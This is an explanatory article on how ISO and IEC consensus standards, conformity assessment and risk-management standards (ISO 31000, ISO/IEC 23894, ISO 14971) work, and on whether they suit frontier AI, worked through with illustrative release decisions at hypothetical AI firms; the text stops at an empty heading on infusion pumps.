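# Formal risk management standards for AI: how ISO-style standards work and whether they can be applied to advanced AI

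## How consensus standards are written and how conformity is checked

A technical standard is a document that specifies how to make, measure or manage something, so that people who have never met can rely on one another's work. Standards cover screw threads, shipping containers and much of what engineers routinely do to keep machines from hurting people, including risk management. Risk management standards set out how an organisation finds what could go wrong, judges how much of it to accept, and deals with the rest. The best known were developed for medical devices, industrial plants and corporate boards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have had a committee writing standards for artificial intelligence since 2017.

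People disagree about whether this system of standards and conformity checks can work for frontier AI as it has for pacemakers. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. The definition is deliberately relative, so a model at the frontier this year may be ordinary in two years. The British government used similar wording for the AI safety summit it held in 2023. Legislators need a definition that a court can apply, so they tend to add a number. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for instance, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Standards writers find a changing definition even harder to work with, because a standard normally describes a type of thing that stays the same for years.

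### What counts as consensus

ISO and IEC define a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2026), the rulebook for ISO and IEC committees, define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Consensus doesn't require unanimity, but the process must try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

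How a committee handles an objection depends mostly on the words "sustained" and "important". To sustain an objection, the objector must raise it at a minuted meeting and maintain it. The committee's leadership then decides whether it comes from an important part of the interests concerned. If it doesn't, they record it and proceed. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they need not succeed, and the rules state that sustained opposition is not a veto. The objector can appeal. If the leadership is unsure whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the participating members can settle the matter.

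So a safety researcher who finds a draft too weak, or a company that finds it too strict, can have the objection heard and recorded in the minutes and still be overruled. Consensus means that no important group sustained opposition that the leadership thought it had to resolve. That is good evidence that people can accept the text, but only indirect evidence that the method in it works.

### From proposal to publication

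ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the two organisations' joint committee for information technology, announced the current edition of the Directives for 1 July 2026, to take effect on 5 October. It replaces the older edition and its three separate supplements. Under the current edition, a draft passes through the stages below. "Participating members" are the national bodies with a duty to vote and contribute in that committee. Others may observe and comment.

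| Stage | Text | Default period | What the text needs to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | 12-week ballot | Two-thirds of participating members voting, with at least four or five of them (depending on the committee's size) naming experts |
| Preparatory | Working draft | None fixed | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee | Committee draft | 8 weeks of comment, up to 16 | Consensus, in the chair's judgement |
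| Enquiry | Draft International Standard | 12-week vote of all national bodies | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft | 6-week vote of all national bodies | The same two thresholds, with no further technical changes |

Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes on these drafts if they lack technical comments. The limit of one-quarter negative votes is often harder to meet than the requirement for two-thirds approval among participating members. Suppose 40 participating members and 10 other national bodies vote on an enquiry draft. If the participating members split 27 to 13, the draft clears two-thirds. Even if all ten others vote yes, the 13 negative votes are 26 per cent of the 50 cast, so the draft fails despite 37 votes in favour.

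ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, went through these stages under slightly older rules. The committee set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019 and approved a justification study in April 2020 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* dates the start of the project to 26 August 2020 and the enquiry draft to 9 November 2022. Britain's national body put that draft on sale five days later and took comments until 2 January 2023 (BSI, *BS ISO/IEC 42001*, 2022), a period that included OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November.

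The final vote ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023, according to the cover of the final draft from ISO/IEC (2023), and the standard came out on 18 December. A reseller's record, iTeh's *Information technology* (2023), gives the due date as 26 August, exactly three years after the start, so the committee was nearly four months late. Forty months is unremarkable for a standard but a long time in AI. The committee had settled the document's plan more than two years before most of the public had used a chatbot of this kind.

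The default ballots and comment periods in the table add up to 38 weeks, and drafting and argument take up the rest of that delay. A chair can skip the committee draft, and a text that passes the enquiry vote without technical changes goes straight to publication, so the rules would let a committee in agreement finish in well under a year. A project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months is automatically cancelled unless it gets an extension, which is available only once and lasts up to 12 months.

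A committee that needs to publish quickly can choose a document with a simpler approval process than a full standard. A Technical Specification suits a subject still under development and needs one eight-week ballot and a two-thirds vote of the participating members. A Publicly Available Specification meets an urgent market need and passes by simple majority. Both can contain requirements, unlike a Technical Report, which only provides information. Once a full standard is published, the committee must review the first edition within five years, and each later confirmation can extend its life by up to 12 more years. The committee can start a revision sooner, but a revision is a new project with its own ballots.

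### Who sits on the committees, and who pays

ISO and IEC are federations of national bodies, such as BSI for the United Kingdom, DIN for Germany at ISO, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States. In joint committees, each country has one vote, and companies cannot vote. The national bodies appoint experts to working groups, which draft the standards. These experts act in a personal capacity, though their employers usually pay for their time. Only non-profit and intergovernmental organisations can join as liaisons, which lets them comment and, in most cases, send experts, but not vote. AI developers therefore usually take part through a national body.

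The committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, subcommittee 42 of the joint committee for information technology. It first met in Beijing in April 2018, and ANSI runs its secretariat. The committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports 49 participating and 26 observing members, more than 800 experts, 40 published documents and 61 projects under way. The liaisons ISO lists for the committee include the OECD, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks. In the business plan, one working group listed data management for AI agents under the next twelve months, and another listed a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence) under five years or more.

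CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, also consist of national bodies. They set up their own AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. An agreement between CEN and ISO lets the European bodies adopt an international text whole. A country may ignore an international standard, but members of CEN and CENELEC must adopt a European one and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Europe has now adopted ISO/IEC 42001, and iTeh's *Information technology* (2026) shows that Slovenia published the European version as a national standard in May 2026.

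The American system is looser. ANSI writes no standards itself but accredits about 200 private developers, including IEEE for electronics and ASTM for materials, and approves their documents as American National Standards if their procedures were open and balanced. For safety standards, ANSI usually considers a voting body balanced if no single interest group, such as manufacturers, holds more than a third of the seats. ISO and IEC set no such limit and leave each national body to take account of the relevant interests in its own country, which some do better than others.

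ISO/IEC list the costs of developing standards as the national bodies' own spending, the Geneva offices (funded mainly by members' dues), travel, and experts' time. Selling the documents recovers some of this. ISO (2023) charges 225 Swiss francs for the 51 pages of ISO/IEC 42001. Expert time probably shapes the text more than the other costs do, because those who can spare an engineer for three years of meetings get to write it. Public funding offsets this advantage a little. The European Commission reports that one fellowship programme has paid over €7 million to more than 900 European experts, an average of less than €8,000 each.

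### What a standard can be about

Standards differ in what they apply to, and overlooking this causes a good deal of confusion about AI standards. A product standard sets properties that a thing must have, such as how hot a handle may get. A test method standard describes how to measure a property, often without setting any limit. For example, IEC 60695-2-11 describes pressing a glowing wire against a finished product to see whether it catches fire. Other documents specify which products have to pass, and at what temperature. A process standard governs a sequence of work, such as the steps for developing the software in a medical device. A management system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns roles, runs its processes and improves them. ISO describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation rather than to examine particular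 applications in detail.

In any of these documents, "shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming conformity must meet, and "should" marks guidance, which they need not follow. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, consists entirely of guidance, so an auditor has no grounds to fail anyone under it.

Two complications recur. First, a standard can require an organisation to have something without specifying its content. "The organisation shall set risk criteria" is binding, for example, but it permits lax criteria. Second, an annex's label may not show whether its contents are requirements. A normative annex is part of what the standard lays down and an informative one is background, but the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 has a normative annex titled "Implementation guidance for AI controls". A reader has to check the verbs in the annex to see what it requires.

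### How a voluntary document comes to bind

The cover of that same final draft carries a warning to reviewers that drafts may become standards that national regulations refer to. Such a reference is the most direct way for a voluntary standard to become mandatory. The National Electrical Code, written by a private American association, is binding in most of the United States because states and cities have adopted it into law. In the EU, the link between standards and law is weaker. A company that follows a standard the Commission has cited for this purpose is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

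Buyers can also make a standard binding by contract. If a hospital or ministry includes a standard in its purchasing terms, a supplier who departs from it is in breach, even if no law requires compliance. A 1995 US statute encourages this by directing federal agencies to use consensus standards, where practical, instead of writing their own. Insurers have a financial interest in standards too. The laboratory that became UL, now one of the best-known names in product safety, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who were paying for fires caused by early electrical wiring.

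Courts also consider standards in negligence cases. Following the relevant standard is evidence that a defendant took reasonable care, and ignoring it is evidence that they did not, but in most places neither is conclusive. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio that could have picked up the storm warning, and few tugs at the time carried one. Judge Learned Hand still found against the owner, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. An AI developer that meets a weak industry standard would face the same argument.

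The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A regulation that follows such a standard for a legitimate aim, such as safety, is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Whether a standard counts as international therefore matters legally. ISO/IEC cite six WTO principles for deciding this, including transparency, openness, and impartiality and consensus. A safety code that a handful of AI companies agreed among themselves would probably have difficulty meeting the openness principle.

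### The conformity assessment chain, on a kettle

Conformity assessment shows that something meets specified requirements, which a standard cannot do on its own. The maker, the customer or an independent third party can carry it out. ISO/IEC 17000 defines the terms, and related standards set requirements for the people who do each job in the process. A metal-bodied electric kettle can illustrate all of these jobs.

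The requirements for the kettle itself are in IEC 60335-1, which covers household appliances generally, and IEC 60335-2-15, which covers appliances that heat liquids. One requirement limits the current that may leak from a portable earthed appliance to 0.75 milliamperes. Testers also run the kettle dry to see whether it becomes dangerous.

A laboratory carries out these tests on a few samples. Laboratories work to ISO/IEC 17025, which covers staff competence, instrument calibration and the handling of measurement uncertainty. The test report applies only to those samples, so an inspector working to ISO/IEC 17020 also checks that the kettles coming off the production line have the same thermostat, wiring and plastic as the one that passed. Inspection relies more on professional judgement than testing does.

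The next step is certification, a third party's written statement that the product meets the requirements. The certifier follows ISO/IEC 17065, under which the people who evaluated the kettle may not also decide whether to certify it. If the kettle is certified, the maker can print the certifier's mark on the box, and in most schemes the certifier checks again from time to time.

Accreditation gives people a reason to trust certifiers. An accreditation body, usually one per country (UKAS in Britain), follows ISO/IEC 17011 to examine laboratories, inspectors and certifiers, and formally recognises those that are competent. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another and accept one another's decisions on that basis, so a shop in Toronto can rely on a laboratory in Hanoi. ISO writes the standards but does not accredit or certify anyone, so an "ISO-certified" organisation has been certified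 by someone else.

The remaining link is the supplier's declaration of conformity, covered by ISO/IEC 17050-1, in which the maker states on its own responsibility that the kettle meets the requirements. EU law requires no outside checking for an ordinary kettle, so the maker can test it in-house, keep the technical file and sign the declaration. Retailers often insist on a third party's mark anyway. How much of the chain a product needs therefore depends on how bad a failure would be and who would bear the consequences.

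The factory may hold a second certificate, to ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the rules for the certifier. The certificate covers how the firm runs itself, so a certified firm can still consistently make dangerous kettles.

In AI, the international committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, has made the most progress on management system certificates. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for those who audit AI management systems, according to the scope in Genorma's *ISO/IEC DIS 42006*. Evidence on what management system certificates achieve is mixed. The committee has made less progress on product certification. It had a joint group with ISO's conformity assessment committee working on schemes for AI systems in 2025, and much of its planned series on testing AI was on the 36-month list.

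A kettle is easy to check because engineers know from a century of shocks, scalds and fires how kettles hurt people, two competent laboratories will measure roughly the same leakage current, and the millionth kettle is nearly identical to the sample tested. None of these conditions holds automatically for a frontier model. Its developer can change it the week after the test, two laboratories that prompt it differently can get different results, and some of the harms that worry people most have never happened.

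### Two meanings of "risk"

The standards also define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the effect can be good or bad and the objectives are the organisation's own. Safety standards, including ISO 14971 for medical devices and IEC 61508 for safety-related control systems, follow ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

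The two definitions of risk differ most when a failure would do far more damage to outsiders than the company itself could lose. Suppose an AI developer worth $5 billion has a model that would bring in $200 million of profit but has a one in a thousand chance of contributing to a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. If the developer's objectives are financial, it can lose at most its own $5 billion value, so its expected loss is $5 million and the release looks worthwhile. Under the safety definition, the expected harm is $1 billion, regardless of the company's finances. The developer must then compare a one in a thousand chance of a trillion-dollar disaster with its risk criteria, which it set beforehand to judge what risk is acceptable.

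ISO 31000's definition of risk lets a company decide whether public safety is one of its objectives, and a conscientious company will include it. The safety definition removes that choice, but it requires a probability. That probability can come from fire statistics for kettles, but somebody has to estimate it for a disaster without precedent. Informed people differ by factors of a hundred on figures like the one in a thousand above.

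## ISO 31000 and its AI version, ISO/IEC 23894

ISO 31000 defines risk in terms of an organisation's own objectives, and most arguments about the standard stem from that definition. The current edition, ISO's *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), has sixteen pages of text, and any organisation can use it for any kind of risk, from a late delivery to an explosion. ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, applies the same method to AI. Neither document sets a limit on acceptable risk.

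### Principles, framework and process

ISO 31000 consists of a set of principles, a framework and a process. Under its eight principles, which are general, risk management should be part of everything the organisation does, structured and comprehensive, tailored to the organisation, open to the people it affects, and responsive to change. It should also be based on the best available information, take account of human behaviour and culture, and improve continually. Few people would disagree with these principles, and it would be hard to prove that a firm had broken one.

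The framework is the set of arrangements for managing risk across the organisation. Top management issues a policy, provides money and staff, and names "risk owners" with the authority to manage particular risks. Managers build risk management into the organisation's decisions, periodically check whether the arrangements work, and improve them. A board or other oversight body makes sure management does this.

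The process is what people do about a particular risk. At an AI developer, a rule that a named executive must approve every release is part of the framework, while the assessment the executive reads before approving a release is part of the process.

### The process, applied to a release decision

Suppose a developer, Firm A, has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Security teams could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and criminals could use it to break into other people's. Firm A must decide whether to sell access to the general public. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

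The process starts with scope, context and criteria. The scope here is one year of public access through Firm A's own servers, which excludes the risk that someone steals the model. The context includes the law, rival products, customers' expectations and Firm A's own culture. To set its risk criteria under ISO's guidance, the organisation should specify how much risk it may take, and of what type, relative to its objectives, and decide how to measure likelihood and consequences. The criteria should reflect its "values, objectives and resources" and take into account its obligations and the views of stakeholders.

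Firm A's objectives are to grow, to lead the market for security tools and to obey the law. It expects a $60 million profit from the release. It decides to accept an expected loss to itself of up to $15 million, a quarter of that profit, provided no single event could cost it more than $500 million.

The next step is identification, in which people find and describe the risks, including those whose sources the organisation does not control. Firm A's staff list several, such as customers accidentally crashing their own systems or a leak of unfixed flaws. The list also includes opportunities, because an effect on objectives can be good. The most serious risk is that criminals could use the model to find an unknown flaw in widely used software and exploit it before anyone can fix it.

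Analysis means working out how likely an event is, how bad its consequences would be and how well the existing controls work. Firm A's security experts estimate a 10 per cent chance of such an attack in the first year, not counting attacks that would have happened anyway. They expect it to cost outsiders about $2 billion. Firm A would lose about $300 million, mostly through claims by its own customers. The expected loss is therefore $200 million for outsiders and $30 million for the firm.

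In the evaluation step, Firm A compares the analysis with its criteria. The expected loss of $30 million is twice what it allows, so it has to respond. It could treat the risk or study it further. ISO's list of possible outcomes also includes reconsidering the objectives, and ISO describes risk criteria as "dynamic", so a firm that doesn't meet its criteria may change them. There are honest reasons for doing that, such as a new law, but the standard has no mechanism for distinguishing them from dishonest ones.

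ISO lists seven options for treatment, which an organisation can combine. The right-hand column below is not part of the standard.

| Treatment option | What it could mean for this release | Harm to outsiders from this release |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the risk by not starting or continuing the activity | Keep the model in-house | None |
| Take or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity | Open access to everyone at once, ahead of rivals | Rises |
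| Remove the source of the risk | Train the model to lose its skill at finding flaws | Falls sharply, if the training works |
| Change the likelihood | Check customers' identities and block suspicious requests | Falls |
| Change the consequences | Give software makers access three months early so that they can fix flaws | Falls |
| Share the risk, for example through contracts or insurance | Cap the firm's liability in its customer contracts | Unchanged |
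| Retain the risk by informed decision | Accept it and record why | Unchanged |

Firm A chooses identity checks and a filter on requests. Its experts then re-estimate the chance of an attack. Their answers run from 1 to 12 per cent, with a median of 4 per cent. At 4 per cent the firm's own expected loss is $12 million, which is within its limit, so it retains the residual risk and releases the model. When a firm retains a risk by informed decision rather than ignoring it, someone with the authority to accept the risk knows what it is and records the decision.

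Monitoring, recording and communication run alongside all these steps. Firm A watches for signs of misuse and sets a date to review its estimates. It writes down its reasoning and talks to software makers and hospitals before the release. It also checks whether its treatments have created new risks, as ISO warns they can. For instance, identity checks leave the firm holding thousands of passport scans that someone might steal.

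### Two firms, one standard, opposite decisions

Suppose that Firm B has trained an identical model and consulted the same experts. Its objectives include preventing serious harm to the public, and its criteria rule out any release with more than a 1 per cent chance per year of an attack that costs outsiders over $1 billion. The experts' estimate of 4 per cent for a public release is four times that limit, so Firm B offers the model only to security teams it has vetted. The experts put the chance for this restricted release at 0.5 per cent.

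Both firms have followed ISO 31000. Each set its criteria at the start, consulted outsiders and recorded its reasons, so a reviewer who checked both files against the standard clause by clause would have no grounds for preferring one. The firms agree on every fact about the model but disagree about whose losses count and how much, which the standard leaves them to decide.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes another criterion that many frontier developers use. They judge marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to a baseline, which may be what a human can do, the company's previous model or a competitor's product. A Firm C could therefore release the model without any safeguards because a rival already sells something similar. If every developer compares its next model with the last one on the market, the total risk can climb year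 after year without any release failing its test. The capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks are also criteria that the developers chose.

The outcome can even depend on which expert estimate a firm uses. Firm A's limit of $15 million in expected loss corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of an attack. The median estimate is within that limit, but one expert's estimate of 12 per cent implies an expected loss of $36 million, which exceeds it. ISO advises firms to document such disagreements and report them to decision-makers. The firm decides whether to act on the median estimate or the highest.

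### Risk matrices and how they misrank

ISO 31000 prescribes no particular technique for analysis. Its companion, IEC 31010, is a catalogue of systematic techniques with guidance on selecting and applying them (ISO/IEC, 2009). The 2019 edition covers ways of deciding between options, such as cost-benefit analysis and decision trees, and ways of setting criteria, such as the principle that an organisation should make safety risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Ziosi and colleagues note that IEC 31010 warns that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical and highly uncertain decisions. Most of these techniques take time and training, and many organisations use a risk matrix instead.

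A risk matrix is a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other, each divided into a few bands. An assessor puts each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour shows the risk's priority. The consultant Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices as a way to get quick results in a workshop and to present data, but he accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings.

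In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) showed that a matrix can mislead even when the assessor places every risk correctly. In the simplest case, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are divided into low and high at 0.5. A risk that is high on both scales rates as high, one that is low on both rates as low, and one that is high on only one rates as medium. A risk with probability 0.9 and severity 0.2 therefore rates as medium, with an expected loss of 0.18, while a risk with 0.49 on both scales rates as low, with an expected loss of 0.24. A firm that addresses risks in order of rating will spend money on the smaller risk first.

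This happens more often when severe events are rarer than mild ones, a pattern that is quite common according to the blog Eight to Late (2009), which explains Cox's argument. Suppose that the probability and severity of every risk on a list add up to 0.75. Risks with both values between 0.25 and 0.5 rate as low, and their expected losses lie between 0.125 and about 0.14. All the others rate as medium, but their expected losses are below 0.125. The matrix therefore gets every comparison between a low and a medium risk wrong. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, because tossing a coin would get half of the comparisons right.

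In the two-by-two matrix, any risk in the high cell has an expected loss of at least 0.25 and any risk in the low cell has less, so a high risk is always larger than a low one. Cox made this the minimum test for a matrix, and many larger grids can pass it if their designers colour them carefully. But risks of different sizes can still get the same rating, and Cox estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

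A risk matrix can give the same rating to risks with very different expected losses. Besides the 4 per cent chance of a $2 billion attack, Firm A's register might also list a 90 per cent chance of small frauds costing $10 million in total. If the top severity band starts at $100 million, both rate as medium, although the expected loss is $80 million for the attack and $9 million for the frauds. The top band also has no upper limit, so an attack costing $200 billion would land in the same cell as one costing $2 billion. Much of the argument about frontier AI concerns unlikely but enormous events, and a matrix puts nearly all of them in that cell.

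Adding more bands to a risk matrix would help somewhat. But a team that has real numbers for likelihood and severity can simply multiply them. Without those numbers, the team is guessing, and the coloured cell hides how rough the guess is. ISO 31000 doesn't require a matrix, though standards did help to spread them. The standards Cox names include AS/NZS 4360, the Australian and New Zealand predecessor of ISO 31000.

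### What ISO/IEC 23894 adds for AI

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) copies the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds AI-specific guidance to some clauses. Three of the eight principles carry the note "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018", and many clauses of the framework only refer back to ISO 31000, so readers need both documents.

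Some of the additions are practical. According to the text published by iTeh, an organisation should keep an inventory of where it develops or uses AI. When an AI system replaces an older system, the organisation can compare the risks of the two, including risks that move from one group of people to another. Developers should track the further uses people find for their systems, though contracts and intellectual property can make this difficult. (A developer that lets people download a model and run it themselves may see almost none of those uses.) The text also warns that past data on AI may be scarce and that staff can lose skills when they rely on AI for decisions.

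The most useful addition for Firm A's decision is a warning that an AI system may affect more people than the developer first expected, and that these may include other parts of society. A team that takes this seriously will consider the hospital that runs the vulnerable software and has never heard of Firm A.

The document ends with three annexes, which list objectives, list sources of risk, and map the risk process onto the life cycle of an AI system. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* includes fairness, privacy, robustness, safety and security among the objectives. The headings for sources of risk are the complexity of the environment, lack of transparency, level of automation, machine learning, hardware, the system's life cycle and the readiness of the technology. These suit a system that sorts loan applications or reads X-rays, where the main worry is that it will make mistakes. Firm A's worry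 is that its model will work very well for a customer who misuses it, and none of the headings covers that risk.

Ziosi and colleagues similarly class ISO/IEC 23894 among standards that mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. Timing explains much of this focus, since the committee published the standard about three months after ChatGPT's release and so had written nearly all of it before then.

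The AI guidance also leaves the gap between Firm A and Firm B unchanged, because the organisation's governing body still sets the overall appetite for risk and managers work within it. In a note near the start, the committee warns that standards define risk in two ways and that this "can often cause confusion".

### Why neither supports a certificate, and where the revisions stand

ISO/IEC 23894, like ISO 31000, contains only guidance, so a certifier has no requirements to check. The 2009 edition of ISO 31000 included the sentence "This International Standard is not intended for the purpose of certification". ISO's marked-up comparison of the two editions shows that the 2018 edition dropped it, but ISO still says on its website that the standard cannot be used for certification. In 2017, the International Accreditation Forum, then the world association of accreditation bodies, ruled out accredited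 certificates to the 2009 edition in *Certification to ISO 31000:2009, Risk management*, calling any such certificate a misuse of the standard.

Buyers can still get the wrong impression. iTeh's sales page for ISO/IEC 23894 has a box headed "Get Certified" with sponsored listings for certifiers. Individuals can also take a course and hold a personal certificate in ISO 31000, but this is evidence of what they have studied, not of how their employer manages risk. No accredited third party has checked a company's claim that its risk management is "aligned with ISO 31000", and Firms A, B and C could all make that claim.

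ISO is revising ISO 31000. It marked the current text for revision in October 2024. According to the Serbian national body's record of the standard, a committee draft was open for comment from 7 January to 1 March 2026. The vote of all national bodies comes after this, so a new edition is unlikely before 2027.

There is no sign of a matching revision to ISO/IEC 23894. OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2026), an entry last updated in July, describes the standard as a companion to ISO 31000:2018 and mentions no successor. The committee must review ISO/IEC 23894 by February 2028. Until then, the two standards may not match, because ISO/IEC 23894 cites the 2018 edition by date, and under its own rules only that edition applies. The previous revision of ISO 31000 moved the risk process from clause 5 to clause 6. If the next revision rearranges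 the clauses again, the AI guidance will still follow those of an edition that ISO has withdrawn.

### The dispute over vagueness

The journal *Risk Analysis* published both an attack on ISO 31000 and a defence of it in 2010, soon after the first edition. Matthew Leitch, a British consultant, wrote the attack, arguing that the standard was unclear, could lead to illogical decisions and was impossible to comply with. He also objected that it contained little about probability, data or models. His claim that compliance was impossible is easier to understand from the 2009 wording, under which an organisation should "at all levels comply" with a list of principles so broad that no large organisation could show it had done so.

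Terje Aven, a Norwegian professor of risk analysis, has argued in several articles that "effect of uncertainty on objectives" allows too many readings to serve as a scientific definition. He says it is unclear whose uncertainty and whose objectives it means, and whether people who have never formulated an objective can be at risk. The last question applies to the hospital in the example, which has not set an objective about avoiding harm from Firm A's model.

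Aven also objects to how ISO 31000 treats probability. The standard uses "likelihood" for any chance of something happening, whether someone has measured it or only has a feeling about it. Firm A's 4 per cent could be a frequency from past attacks, the output of a model or the average hunch of six experts. Aven wants analysts to report both a probability and the strength of the knowledge behind it. This seems the most important of the criticisms for frontier AI, since there are hardly any frequencies to use. ISO 31000 says that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify and recommends combining several techniques, but offers no further guidance.

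The 2018 revision didn't settle these complaints. It cut the defined terms from 29 to 8 and left others, such as "risk criteria" and "residual risk", to a separate vocabulary, which made the text easier to read but no more precise.

Grant Purdy, an Australian risk specialist who helped to write the standard, defended it in *ISO 31000:2009* (Purdy, 2010) as a simple, shared way of thinking about risk that would begin to clear up the inconsistencies between fields. People with their own terminology would have to give some of it up, which he regarded as an unavoidable consequence of standardisation. A common process has some value because it makes people discover where their meanings differ. At an AI developer, for example, the engineers, the lawyers and the board may all mean different things by "high risk".

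The common vocabulary never became universal, however. Lecture slides headed *govern well thy appetite lest sin surprise thee and her* recount, from Purdy's article, that the IEC's advisory committee on safety withdrew its support while ISO was still drafting the standard. The committee argued that safety was a special case and that any risk to people was unacceptable. The drafters answered that most human activities carry some risk to safety and that a uniform process was still useful. They were surely right that nobody can run a railway or a software company at zero risk, but the committee was right that harm to people needs separate treatment. Safety standards still use their own definition of risk.

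Purdy's defence also limits what anyone can fairly expect of ISO 31000. According to its own text, the 2009 edition was "not intended to promote uniformity of risk management across organizations". So it is unfair to blame the standard for letting Firm A and Firm B decide differently, but neither firm can cite it as evidence that its decision was safe. Ziosi and colleagues work within this limit by taking the sequence of steps from ISO 31000 and most of the content from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk in terms of harm.

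### When the harm falls on outsiders

Some passages in ISO 31000 do favour outsiders. Under the standard, a firm should consider its obligations and stakeholders' views when it sets criteria, and the consequences for external stakeholders when it evaluates a risk. Its reasons for a treatment should go beyond economics. But the firm can reject stakeholders' views after considering them, and the 2009 edition defined consultation as working through "influence rather than power". If hospitals tell Firm A that a 4 per cent chance is too high, Firm A can record their objection and still release the model.

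The list of treatment options shows most clearly how a firm's criteria can leave out harm to outsiders. Suppose Firm A had skipped the identity checks and the filter, and had instead capped its liability in its customer contracts, so that an attack would cost it $120 million rather than $300 million. At the original 10 per cent probability, its expected loss would again be $12 million. By the firm's criteria, the contract clause is as good as the safeguards, and probably cheaper. But the expected loss to outsiders is $200 million with the clause, compared with $80 million with the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues leave transferring and accepting risk out of their account of mitigation because neither makes harm less likely or less severe.

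Risk can also build up across an industry without appearing in any one firm's assessment. If ten developers each meet Firm B's strict limit of 1 per cent, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such attack in a year could reach about 9.6 per cent. ISO 31000 covers the risks an organisation faces, but an industry is not an organisation and has no risk owner.

A narrow view of objectives can also make a firm too cautious. If Firm A's model would save hospitals $500 million by finding flaws before criminals do, but Firm A could charge for only a small part of that, it might withhold a model that the public would be better off having. Firm B's rule could lead to a similar mistake, because it covers the attacks a release might cause but not those it might prevent.

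The groups involved in developing a standard probably affect how much attention outsiders get. ISO's list of organisations in liaison with the ISO 31000 committee includes bodies for accountants, internal auditors and corporate risk managers, as well as the Society for Risk Analysis. It includes no consumer group or trade union, whereas the AI committee has both in liaison. However, the ISO 31000 committee has set up an ad hoc group on societal risk management.

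The process would work just as well with criteria from outside the firm. The 2009 edition noted that organisations can derive criteria from laws and other standards. If a law set the limit at a 1 per cent chance of a billion-dollar attack, Firm A could follow the same steps, with the same experts, and arrive at Firm B's decision. Product-safety standards such as ISO 14971 partly constrain a firm's criteria by defining risk as harm to people, and leave a regulator to review the maker's judgement.

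Liability law could also prevent the public release. If Firm A had to pay for all the damage from an attack, its expected loss at a 4 per cent probability would be at least $80 million. That is more than the profit it hopes to make, so its own criteria would rule out the release. The incentive weakens once the damage exceeds what the firm can pay, because a firm cannot lose more than it is worth.

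## ISO 14971 for medical devices and the European draft that extends its method to AI

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires a manufacturer to assess harm to other people, not to its own finances. The current edition, ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), applies to any device from a syringe to diagnostic software, and ISO confirmed it in March 2025. The standard contains requirements, so an assessor can fail a manufacturer that skips a step.

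A European committee has used much the same method as ISO 14971 in prEN 18228, a draft standard for AI. The method suits devices with a known use and a record of accidents. Some AI systems resemble such devices fairly closely, but general-purpose models hardly do.

### From hazard to harm

The basic terms come from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is for committees that draft safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard.

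An infusion pump, for example, feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. If the drug is morphine, the hazard is the morphine in the pump. The hazardous situation is that too much of it flows into the patient, and the harm is that the patient stops breathing. Many overdoses do no lasting damage because a nurse notices in time, so it helps to estimate separately how often overdoses happen and how often they injure someone. The manufacturer can also act to prevent the overdose or to keep it from injuring the patient.

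Before looking for hazards, the manufacturer writes down the intended use, including which patients and drugs the pump is for and who will operate it. It then adds reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a nurse typing 50 instead of 5.0 or silencing an alarm that keeps going off. These descriptions limit the search for hazards. A pump for adults in intensive care has different hazards from one a patient takes home, and without knowing which it is, nobody could tell when the list was complete.

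### An infusion pump in figures

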